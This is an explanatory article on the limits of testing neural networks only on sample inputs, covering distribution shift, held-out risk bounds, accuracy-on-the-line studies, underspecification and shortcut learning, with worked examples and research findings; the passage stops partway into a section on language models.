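# Why testing a neural network's outputs on some inputs may not show how it behaves on others

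## What an input-output test measures

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply, through a long chain of additions and multiplications. An automatic procedure called training gradually adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, the weights, until its outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so people judge it mainly by running it on a sample of inputs, comparing its outputs with the right answers and reporting a score. This is called input-output evaluation, or behavioural testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls it the default way of assessing deep learning systems.

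A score of this kind describes how the network behaves on inputs like those in the sample. The network may behave quite differently on other inputs, and the score may not show it.

### Risk and the held-out test

Once training ends and the weights stop changing, a network is a fixed function, f. The same input always gives the same output. (A language model that picks its words partly at random fits this description too, if one counts as its output the probability it gives to each possible reply.)

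A network's inputs come from a particular setting, such as a camera on a car, the patients of one hospital, or the users of a chatbot. The input distribution, P, describes which inputs occur in that setting, how often each kind occurs, and what the right answer to each is. A loss, ℓ, assigns a number to each answer, usually 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, but the choice of loss depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a University of Copenhagen textbook, gives the example of a fire alarm for which a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000.

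The risk of the network is its average loss under P:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where the input X and its right answer Y come from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Both are defined in terms of P, so a network's accuracy is always its accuracy under a particular distribution.

Nobody can compute the risk directly, since that would require every input P could produce. A held-out test estimates it: the developer sets some examples aside at random, trains the network on the rest, and then scores it on the held-out examples. Training fits the weights to the training examples, so performance on those examples can be misleading. Seldin gives the extreme case of a program that answers by looking up the most similar example it has stored. It makes no errors on its training set and usually makes plenty elsewhere. The held-out examples had no influence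 on the weights, so for the finished network they are interchangeable with new examples from P, and the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the risk. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from P, which means it covers only an average under that one distribution.

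Examples labelled as a test set may not work as one. If a developer tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on the test set, the winner's score is too high on average, because the method was chosen partly by luck. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition based on a single shot. Another problem is that language models are trained on much of the web, including published tests. According to Barez and colleagues, even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score.

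### How precise the estimate is

Suppose that the test is clean. How far can the score lie from the true accuracy? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, gives a limit for n independent test items:

Probability that the two differ by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 items, ε is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the test estimates the accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. For 100 items the margin is 13.6 points, ten times as wide, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

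These margins are conservative because the inequality holds for every sample size and every accuracy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) instead uses the bell-curve approximation, which gives about 2,500 items for a standard deviation of one percentage point in measured accuracy. It adds that thousands of papers a year present improvements of that size or smaller as important.

Choosing among many networks widens the margin of error by little. If a developer tests 1,000 networks, all fixed before the test, on the same 10,000 items, Seldin's version of the bound for many candidates gives 95% confidence that none of them has a true error rate more than 2.2 percentage points above its tested rate. For a single network, the margin is 1.2 points.

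The formula includes the number of test items but nothing about the network, such as its size, design or training data. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) emphasizes that the guarantee holds for any model, learning algorithm and training set, provided that the test items are an independent sample from the true target distribution. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so 10,000 frames from twenty drives are not 10,000 independent items, and the real margin is wider than the formula gives. If later inputs come from a different distribution, the formula does not apply to them, however large the test.

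*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Real labelled images were expensive, so the company added images from a video-game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the network had learned to detect that texture. The test score was a good estimate of the detector's accuracy only on images from the game engine.

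### The same network in daylight and in snow

A made-up case shows how much can depend on the mix of inputs alone. A driving network reads road scenes. It is right on 99% of daylight scenes and on 60% of snow scenes. The developer tests it on a sample with 2% snow:

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.2%.

A buyer then uses it in a place where 80% of the scenes are snow:

0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 60% = 67.8%.

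The function is the same, so every scene that gave a right answer before would still give one. The average changed because the inputs changed. A larger test with the same 2% of snow scenes would only have measured the 98.2% more precisely.

The single figure also doesn't show how badly the network does on snow scenes. A network that was right on every daylight scene but only 10% of snow scenes would also score 98.2% in the developer's test, but it would score 28% in the buyer's town. A developer who reports daylight and snow separately can at least reweight the two figures for a new mix of scenes, though with only 200 snow scenes in a test of 10,000, the snow figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

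### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train or test a network and that of the data it later receives. Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise. Researchers sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. The first three definitions in the table come from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025). The fourth follows *Mind the GAP* (2024), which describes the later data as the same groups with different weights.

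| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer to a given input | A vision network trained on daytime images works at night |
| Label shift | How often each answer is the right one | What the inputs with a given answer look like | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The right answer to a given input | How often each input occurs | The usual word for a soft drink differs between parts of the United States |
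| Change in subgroup mix | The share of each subgroup | The inputs and answers within each subgroup | Snow rises from 2% of scenes to 80% |

These kinds of shift overlap. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a label shift is also a covariate shift when every input has exactly one right answer. The snow example is both a covariate shift and a change in subgroup mix.

Shifts between testing and use differ in what the tester does not know, and this difference is the important one for what a test can miss. In concept shift, the test covered the inputs and the tester knows the network's outputs on them, but the right answers have changed. In the extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, and no study of the network, inside or out, could have predicted the drop in its score. Label shift and a new mix of familiar subgroups are milder. The tester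 can measure accuracy separately for each answer or subgroup, and those figures stay valid. The tester still lacks a fact about the world, which is how common each answer or subgroup will be.

When covariate shift brings inputs that the test did not contain, the right answers do not change. Anyone can say what a car should do at a snow-covered junction, and the only unknown is what f outputs there. The same holds when a whole subgroup is missing from the data, which *Change is Hard* (2023) lists as a separate type of shift called attribute generalization. These are the shifts for which knowing more about the network could, in principle, replace the missing test.

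Inputs unlike the training data are also common. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list ordinary causes such as a camera that starts to blur, more fog than the designers expected, and software that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. Safety engineers address this by specifying an operational design domain, the range of conditions within which their safety claims hold. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a sign reader built for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may still be new to the network if it hardly appears in the training images, so the specified domain may not match the range of inputs the network handles well.

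Using a network can shift the distribution of its inputs. If a bank finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts lending on that basis, other applicants will start wearing them, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

### Three claims a tester might make

"The network scored 98.2%" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that it got 98.2% of the tested inputs right, which the tester can establish by counting. A stronger claim is that it would get about 98.2% right on other inputs like these. To support that, the tester needs a result such as Hoeffding's inequality, and its conditions must hold. The strongest claim is that the network follows a certain rule, for example that it brakes because it recognises pedestrians.

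*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set. People often confuse the two. The paper evaluates 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement of the work, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but there isn't good evidence that it would do better on another set of questions of the same kind.

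The same work shows that two tests can produce similar average scores but different patterns of results. The models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models were more consistent on the table problems when given the same question again, and their performance varied more from one question to another.

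Neither kind of accuracy, whatever its margin of error, establishes which rule the network follows. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues this for tests of whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Such tests can find violations within a fixed set of test conditions, but they do not by themselves single out one explanation of the behaviour. The number of explanations left after a test depends on how many were possible at the start, and for a neural network that is a great many. For example, there are 2 to the power 784 possible pictures of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, which is roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. A test on 10,000 of them shows the network's outputs for those pictures, and its outputs for the rest have to be inferred.

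Two networks that follow different rules can give the same outputs on every input in a test and different outputs on other inputs. Even a tester who cares only about behaviour therefore needs to know which rule a network follows. The rule would not matter to that tester if the networks agreed on every possible input, but no one tests every possible input.

A tester can learn more about how a network behaves on untested inputs by choosing the test inputs carefully. D'Amour and colleagues describe stress tests that score each subgroup separately, draw inputs from a deliberately different distribution, or change one detail that should not affect the output and check whether it does. These are often far more informative than one overall score, but they are still input-output tests and depend on someone thinking of the right inputs to try.

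### Behavioural and mechanistic study

The alternative is to look at the computation itself. A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The numbers that pass through the network as it processes a given input are its activations.

A unit in one layer might have weights 2 and −1. If it receives 3 and 4, it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, it computes −2, and under a common design it passes on 0 in place of any negative number. If every input in a test leaves this unit at 0, the weights the next layer applies to its output only ever multiply 0, so the test score would be the same whatever their values. Those weights could affect the network's output only on an input that makes the unit pass on a positive number.

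Barez and colleagues define two ways of studying a network. Behavioural interpretability studies the model through pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set and treats everything in between as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines how the internal computations, meaning the activations and the weights that produce them, relate to the model's behaviour. They define a mechanism as the organisation of these internal parts that produces a particular behaviour. As evidence, they require the researcher to intervene, for instance by disabling part of the network, and see whether the behaviour changes, rather than only observe that an activation accompanies a behaviour.

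Behavioural tests are fast, take little work, and need only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Mechanistic study takes much more work and needs access to the weights and activations, which outsiders often lack. It also still depends partly on which inputs are sampled, because the weights are the same for every input but activations exist only for inputs that someone runs. For example, a researcher who has studied a driving network's activations only on daylight scenes has not yet seen its activations in snow.

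## When a test result carries over to other inputs

A network's results on one input distribution, P, can sometimes be used to work out its score on another, Q. This is easiest when Q contains the same kinds of inputs as P in different proportions, because the tester can then calculate the new score from the existing results.

### Reweighting a test score

Suppose that the change from P to Q is a covariate shift. Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of an input x under the two distributions. Then

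R_Q(f) = E_P[ w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y) ], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

Importance weighting still averages over inputs from P, but weights each one in proportion to how much more common it is under Q than under P. The tester already has the network's outputs and needs only the weights, which can be estimated from inputs collected in the new setting, even if nobody knows the right answers to them.

Take the driving network again, with a test of 10,000 scenes. It got 9,702 of the 9,800 daylight scenes right and 120 of the 200 snow scenes. For a town where 80% of scenes are snow, each daylight scene has weight 0.20 / 0.98 = 0.204 and each snow scene has weight 0.80 / 0.02 = 40:

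(9,702 × 0.204 + 120 × 40) / 10,000 = 67.8%.

The buyer would find this figure, and the developer can compute it without leaving the office. However, 200 scenes now determine four-fifths of the score, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 0.3 to about 5.4 percentage points by the bell-curve approximation.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that every input that can occur under Q can also occur under P. Suppose the scenes in another town are 10% flooded roads, 70% snow and 20% daylight, and the test contained no floods. The weight for a flooded road would be 0.10 / 0, which is undefined. Daylight and snow contribute 0.20 × 99% + 0.70 × 60% = 61.8%, and the floods add between 0 and 10 points, so the accuracy lies between 61.8% and 71.8%. The width of that range always equals the share of Q that the test left out, so testing more daylight and snow scenes would not narrow it.

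Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so in practice testers sort them into kinds and reweight the kinds. This works only if the scenes within each kind are alike in both places. Suppose 160 of the 200 snow scenes showed light snow and 40 showed heavy snow, and the network was right on 70% of the light-snow scenes and 20% of the heavy-snow scenes. Together they give the 60% in the developer's report. In a town where all the snow is heavy, the true accuracy is 0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 20% = 35.8%, while the reweighted score is still 67.8%. The developer could have avoided the mistake by recording how deep the snow was, but would have needed to know that snow depth affects this network's accuracy.

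### A limit on the error under a new distribution

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a more general result in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), which does not require overlap. It applies to any classifier f that belongs to some class of rules H. For a neural network, H could be all the functions that a network of that design can compute, whatever its weights. With the 0-or-1 loss, the result is

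R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the error rate under the original distribution, which a held-out test estimates.

D(P, Q) measures how well the rules in H distinguish P from Q. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q, and D is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of rules in H. If D is small, no two rules in H can agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on many of the new ones.

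λ is the smallest total error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), that any single rule h in H can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both settings.

To prove the bound, let h be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or f and h disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. They disagree at most D more often under Q than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h). Adding these up gives the bound.

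Testing on inputs from P gives only R_P(f). To estimate D, the tester needs inputs from Q, but not their right answers. A common approximation is to train a separate classifier to predict which distribution an input came from and measure its accuracy. To estimate λ, the tester needs right answers under Q, and developers who lack them usually assume that λ is small. This is reasonable for snow, because the same driving rules apply in both kinds of weather. It is wrong if the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The pictures are the same, so D is 0, but any rule that labels each picture "cat" or "dog" is wrong about it either before or after the swap. λ is therefore 1, and the bound allows f to be wrong on every picture after the swap.

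For neural networks, D is often too large for the bound to be useful. A flexible design can produce two networks that agree on every daylight scene and disagree on every snow scene. They would disagree on 2% of the developer's scenes and 80% of the buyer's, so D is at least 0.78. Even if λ is zero, the bound on the error rate is at least 1.8% + 78% = 79.8%, while the actual error rate is 32.2%.

This is because D depends on what any two networks in H could do, and the developer has only one network. Evidence that this network belongs to a narrower class, such as networks that ignore the effects of snow on a picture, would let the developer use a smaller D, but a score on daylight scenes cannot provide that evidence.

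Some training methods try to reduce D by making a network represent inputs from the two distributions in the same way. They can fail if this increases λ. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares several such methods on image sets in which an irrelevant attribute, such as the background or a person's gender, usually goes with the right answer. Matching the distributions often aligned the irrelevant attribute but not the relevant features. Some methods did worse on the new data than ordinary training without adaptation.

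### Accuracy on the line

The bound allows a wide range of accuracies under Q, but real networks may fall in only a small part of it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for a pattern across more than 3,000 models, most of them trained to classify images. Some were neural networks of various designs, and others used older methods such as nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by looking up similar stored ones. For each pair of distributions, the researchers trained many models on data from the first and tested them on both. They then plotted each model as a point, with its two accuracies as coordinates.

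They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. The table gives R² for some of the pairs. R² is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line and 0 when a line explains none of the variation.

| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
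|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in much the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large set of web photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in much the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with random noise, equally strong in every direction | 0.44 |

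Models usually did worse on the shifted data than on the original test, but the drop was predictable from their original accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the same line relating the two accuracies. Within such a family of models, the two tests give almost exactly the same ranking.

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical setting. Two classes of points form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds and changes how far they spread. If α is the factor by which the centres draw closer together and γ is the factor by which the clouds widen, then for a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

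Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% become 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%. The clouds also move in a random direction, whose effect on accuracy shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

This proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, two with the same original accuracy can have very different accuracies after the shift. The shape of the clouds also matters. Photographs vary a great deal in some features and very little in others, and noise of equal strength in every direction changes the low-variation features proportionally more. A model may rely on those features without losing accuracy on the original test. When the researchers gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs,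 R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

To use a line for prediction, a tester has to know where it is, which normally means testing other models on Q with the correct answers available. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds that when accuracies follow a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require the correct answers, so the tester can estimate the line without them, but still needs inputs from Q and several networks to run on them.

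### Where the line weakens or reverses

The clearest exception in the 2021 experiments was tumour detection. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in patches of breast tissue, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Altering the training images heavily, so that the models saw more variety, reduced it.

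Training on other data first can also change the relationship. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photographs. The two groups had R² values of 0.88 and 0.54, respectively. On the satellite images, though, the same extra training moved models along the existing line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet contains a wider range of camera angles, which helps with cameras in new places but not with satellites, which always photograph the ground from directly above. So a tester who knows that a network had extra training still can't say in advance which line to use.

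In all these cases, a higher score on the original test was at worst a weak guide to performance on other inputs. But Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real data on which the models that did better on the original distribution did worse on the shifted one. Developers commonly train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best original score. On such data, they would discard the versions that work best in the new setting. Researchers who select models in the same way before studying distribution shift never see the reversal, which may be one reason earlier studies missed it.

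Errors in the training data are one possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that such errors, combined with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the correlation negative. To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to distinguish it from correctly labelled ones, and it can use irrelevant details to do so. Relying on these details may cause few errors while they vary as they did in training, but many once they vary differently. The researchers proved a version of this for linear classifiers, giving conditions under which the error on shifted data must be large.

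Developers of language models often add a second test from a different source, and treat a good score on it as a sign that the model has learned the task properly. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks whether success on one such test predicts success on another. Scores on the two tend to rise together because both depend on how good the model is at the original task, so the study first removes the part of each score that original performance explains. The remaining parts were sometimes positively correlated and sometimes negatively, and the direction could differ between models for the same two tests. A good score on one extra test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on inputs from yet another source.

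The pattern can also fail when the new data contains new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how useful their learned features were for classifying other kinds of object. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed markedly on the new classes, depending on training settings such as the step size of each update. They also compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some designs the older set did better on other data. These results don't contradict the lines that Miller and colleagues found, because new classes change the task itself, which is a harder shift than fog or a new hospital. They do matter to developers who choose a network by its ImageNet score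 and then use it for a different task.

### Easy questions asked many times

These comparisons are all between averages, which can carry over almost perfectly even when success on a particular question doesn't carry over to a slightly different one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 current language models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and has to name the colour of the third letter of each word.

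*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four questions. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. The strictest score counts a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

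The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. All five got 100% on a lenient score that requires only one success in four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so consistently. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of families, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

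Some drop is expected, because passing a family requires 16 right answers rather than one. If each of Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would pass only 70% of families (0.978 to the power 16). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in relatively few families. In most families, then, one right answer was a good sign that the rest would be right too, but a single overall score doesn't show which families are the exceptions.

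The strict score also counts two kinds of failure together. A model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. It may also handle one variant of a question worse than another, and only this second kind is a failure to carry over to new inputs.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so these are easy questions that models are unusually likely to miss. Error rates on everyday questions in general are probably lower. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single try, below the best models.

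The errors were concentrated by subject as well as by family. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. If a warehouse used one of these models only to count boxes in photographs, almost all of its inputs would be of a kind that the models often get wrong, so it would need a separate score for counting questions.

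## Networks that score the same and follow different rules

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, and outputs w1x1 + w2x2. In all the developer's data, the two inputs are equal and the right answer is their shared value. The table gives the outputs for three choices of weights.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Output on (3, 3) | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
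| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 |

Whenever both inputs equal some value t, the output is (w1 + w2)t, so any two weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. For example, the weights (7, −6) would pass the test but give 7 on the input (1, 0). More test items with equal inputs would not distinguish these networks, because the output on such items depends only on the sum of the weights, while the output on (1, 0) is w1.

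The weights a network ends up with depend on the weights it starts with. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a weight in proportion to the network's error and to the input that the weight multiplies. Since the two inputs are always equal during training, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. A network that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1). Developers usually draw the starting weights at random, so the output on (1, 0) depends on the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

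Forecasting an epidemic involves the same difficulty. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D themselves. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, infections grow by about 10% a day, and at the peak 15% of the population is infected at once. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, the early growth is the same but the peak is only 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

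Genetic prediction is even more like the two-input example. Some genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor can use one in place of another. The same researchers used UK Biobank, a large British health database, to build 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives of the same clusters of variants. The predictors did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people from outside the mainly British training group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

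### Structural failure and underspecification

A training procedure (the network design, the data and all the settings) can usually produce many networks with almost the same held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues call this set of networks F*, and they call the procedure underspecified if F* contains many networks. This matters when those networks behave differently on other inputs. F* may well include a network that follows a sound rule, but if the developer selects only by the score, nothing in the procedure favours that network over the others.

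Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which a misleading feature improves predictions on the original distribution, so a sound rule cannot get the best score. The two-input network would fail structurally if x1 were a slightly noisy measurement of the right answer, while x2 matched the answer exactly in the developer's data but not in later use. The weights (0, 1) would then have the lowest error. Training would approach them from any starting point, and collecting more data of the same kind would make that outcome more certain.

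Surgical ink is their example of a structural failure. Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on ink markings, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor's judgment may use information not in the photograph, such as the patient's history, so a network that ignored the ink would have done worse on this data. But in a clinic that used the network to help with diagnosis, the doctor would not yet have marked the lesion. Comparing the network's outputs on two photographs of the same harmless mole, one with ink and one without, would show whether it relies on the ink.

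### Shortcuts in photographs

Ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answers on the test inputs but not in general. Backgrounds can be shortcuts too. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can label cows by detecting grass, and it would then fail to label a cow on a beach.

A network that relies on grass to recognise cows could be either kind of failure. If the cow's shape is clear in every photograph, a network that uses shape can score as well as one that uses grass, so the procedure is underspecified. If some cows are too distant or blurred to recognise, grass helps with those photographs, and a network that ignores grass scores worse.

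Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe the same problem with photographs of birds in nature and cars in cities. A developer who wants the network to recognise a bird in a street has to add the information that the label refers to the object's shape, because the photographs do not contain it. For traffic signs or medical images, it can make sense to rely on colour or texture instead.

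Other objects in a picture can affect how a network labels an animal. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) mentions a network that recognised monkeys accurately in their usual surroundings but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human. In the training photographs, guitars tended to appear with people, not monkeys.

### How to tell the two failures apart

One way to check whether a training procedure is underspecified is to train the network several times, changing only the random seed. If the network needs a misleading feature to get the best score, every run should rely on that feature and fail in much the same way. If the runs have equal test scores but fail to different degrees, the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use this check throughout their experiments.

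The check can miss an underspecified procedure when all the runs fail in the same way, because training may arrive at the same shortcut every time even though a sound rule would score as well. A more direct check is to block the suspect feature and train again. If the test score falls, the feature was helping, and if it stays the same, the network could have scored as well without the feature.

Their hospital experiment included both checks. The networks used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning, and staff order extra ones at other hours for patients they are watching closely. The time of a test can therefore help predict an injury, but it partly reflects how one hospital works, so it may not help elsewhere.

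The researchers trained 15 networks, using three designs with five random seeds each. Their scores on the ordinary test ranged from 34.6 to 36.6, where higher is better. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions on the altered records, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day scored as well on the ordinary test as those trained with it.

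Changing the seed may reach only a small part of F*. To search more of it, Teney and colleagues train several networks together and penalise any two that respond to the same features. For each training input, they compute how each network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. These values define a direction for each network. The penalty is highest when two networks have the same direction and zero when their directions are at right angles. In the two-input example, the direction is (w1, w2), so the networks (1, 0) and (0, 1) incur no penalty. A second penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that rarely occur in real photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel. On a task of answering questions about photographs, this method produced three networks that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of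 the images.

### Retrained image networks under stress tests

To tell apart networks that score the same but follow different rules, a tester needs inputs on which those rules give different outputs. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test to find them. Stratified tests compare subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Shifted tests use a new distribution, such as blurred photographs. Contrastive tests change one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman".

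In one experiment, researchers tested image classifiers on images unlike their training data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, each starting from the same network already trained on 300 million other images. They then tested both groups on artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

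| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones. The larger network, trained on more data, did much better on every test, but its copies' scores still varied, especially when the contrast changed.

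The shared drop is much larger than these differences. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's score by 56 points, and the choice of seed cannot explain a drop that occurred in every copy. Some of the drop was unavoidable, since pixelation removes detail from the image. The experiment shows that an ordinary ImageNet score leaves part of a network's robustness undetermined, but not that underspecification accounts for most of the errors.

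The copies also differed on the ordinary test. Two ResNet-50 copies with nearly equal accuracy gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet images. The test outputs were identical in the two-input example, but here only the overall scores nearly matched. A tester can therefore find some differences between two real networks by comparing their outputs item by item, without any new inputs.

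In the smaller medical imaging experiments, the researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Each started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and they differed only in the random starting weights used for further training, called fine-tuning. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the ten networks' scores varied more than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) would not easily explain the increase. Two of the networks estimated risk with similar reliability for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

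The evidence was weaker for ten networks that classified skin conditions. The researchers tested whether the networks varied more than chance would explain on each of four skin types, and found that they did on one, with a p-value of 0.03. Across four independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. The researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

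### One hundred copies of a language model

In sentence inference, a network classifies whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network can get this right with a word-overlap rule, which outputs "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. But the rule also outputs "implies", incorrectly, when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

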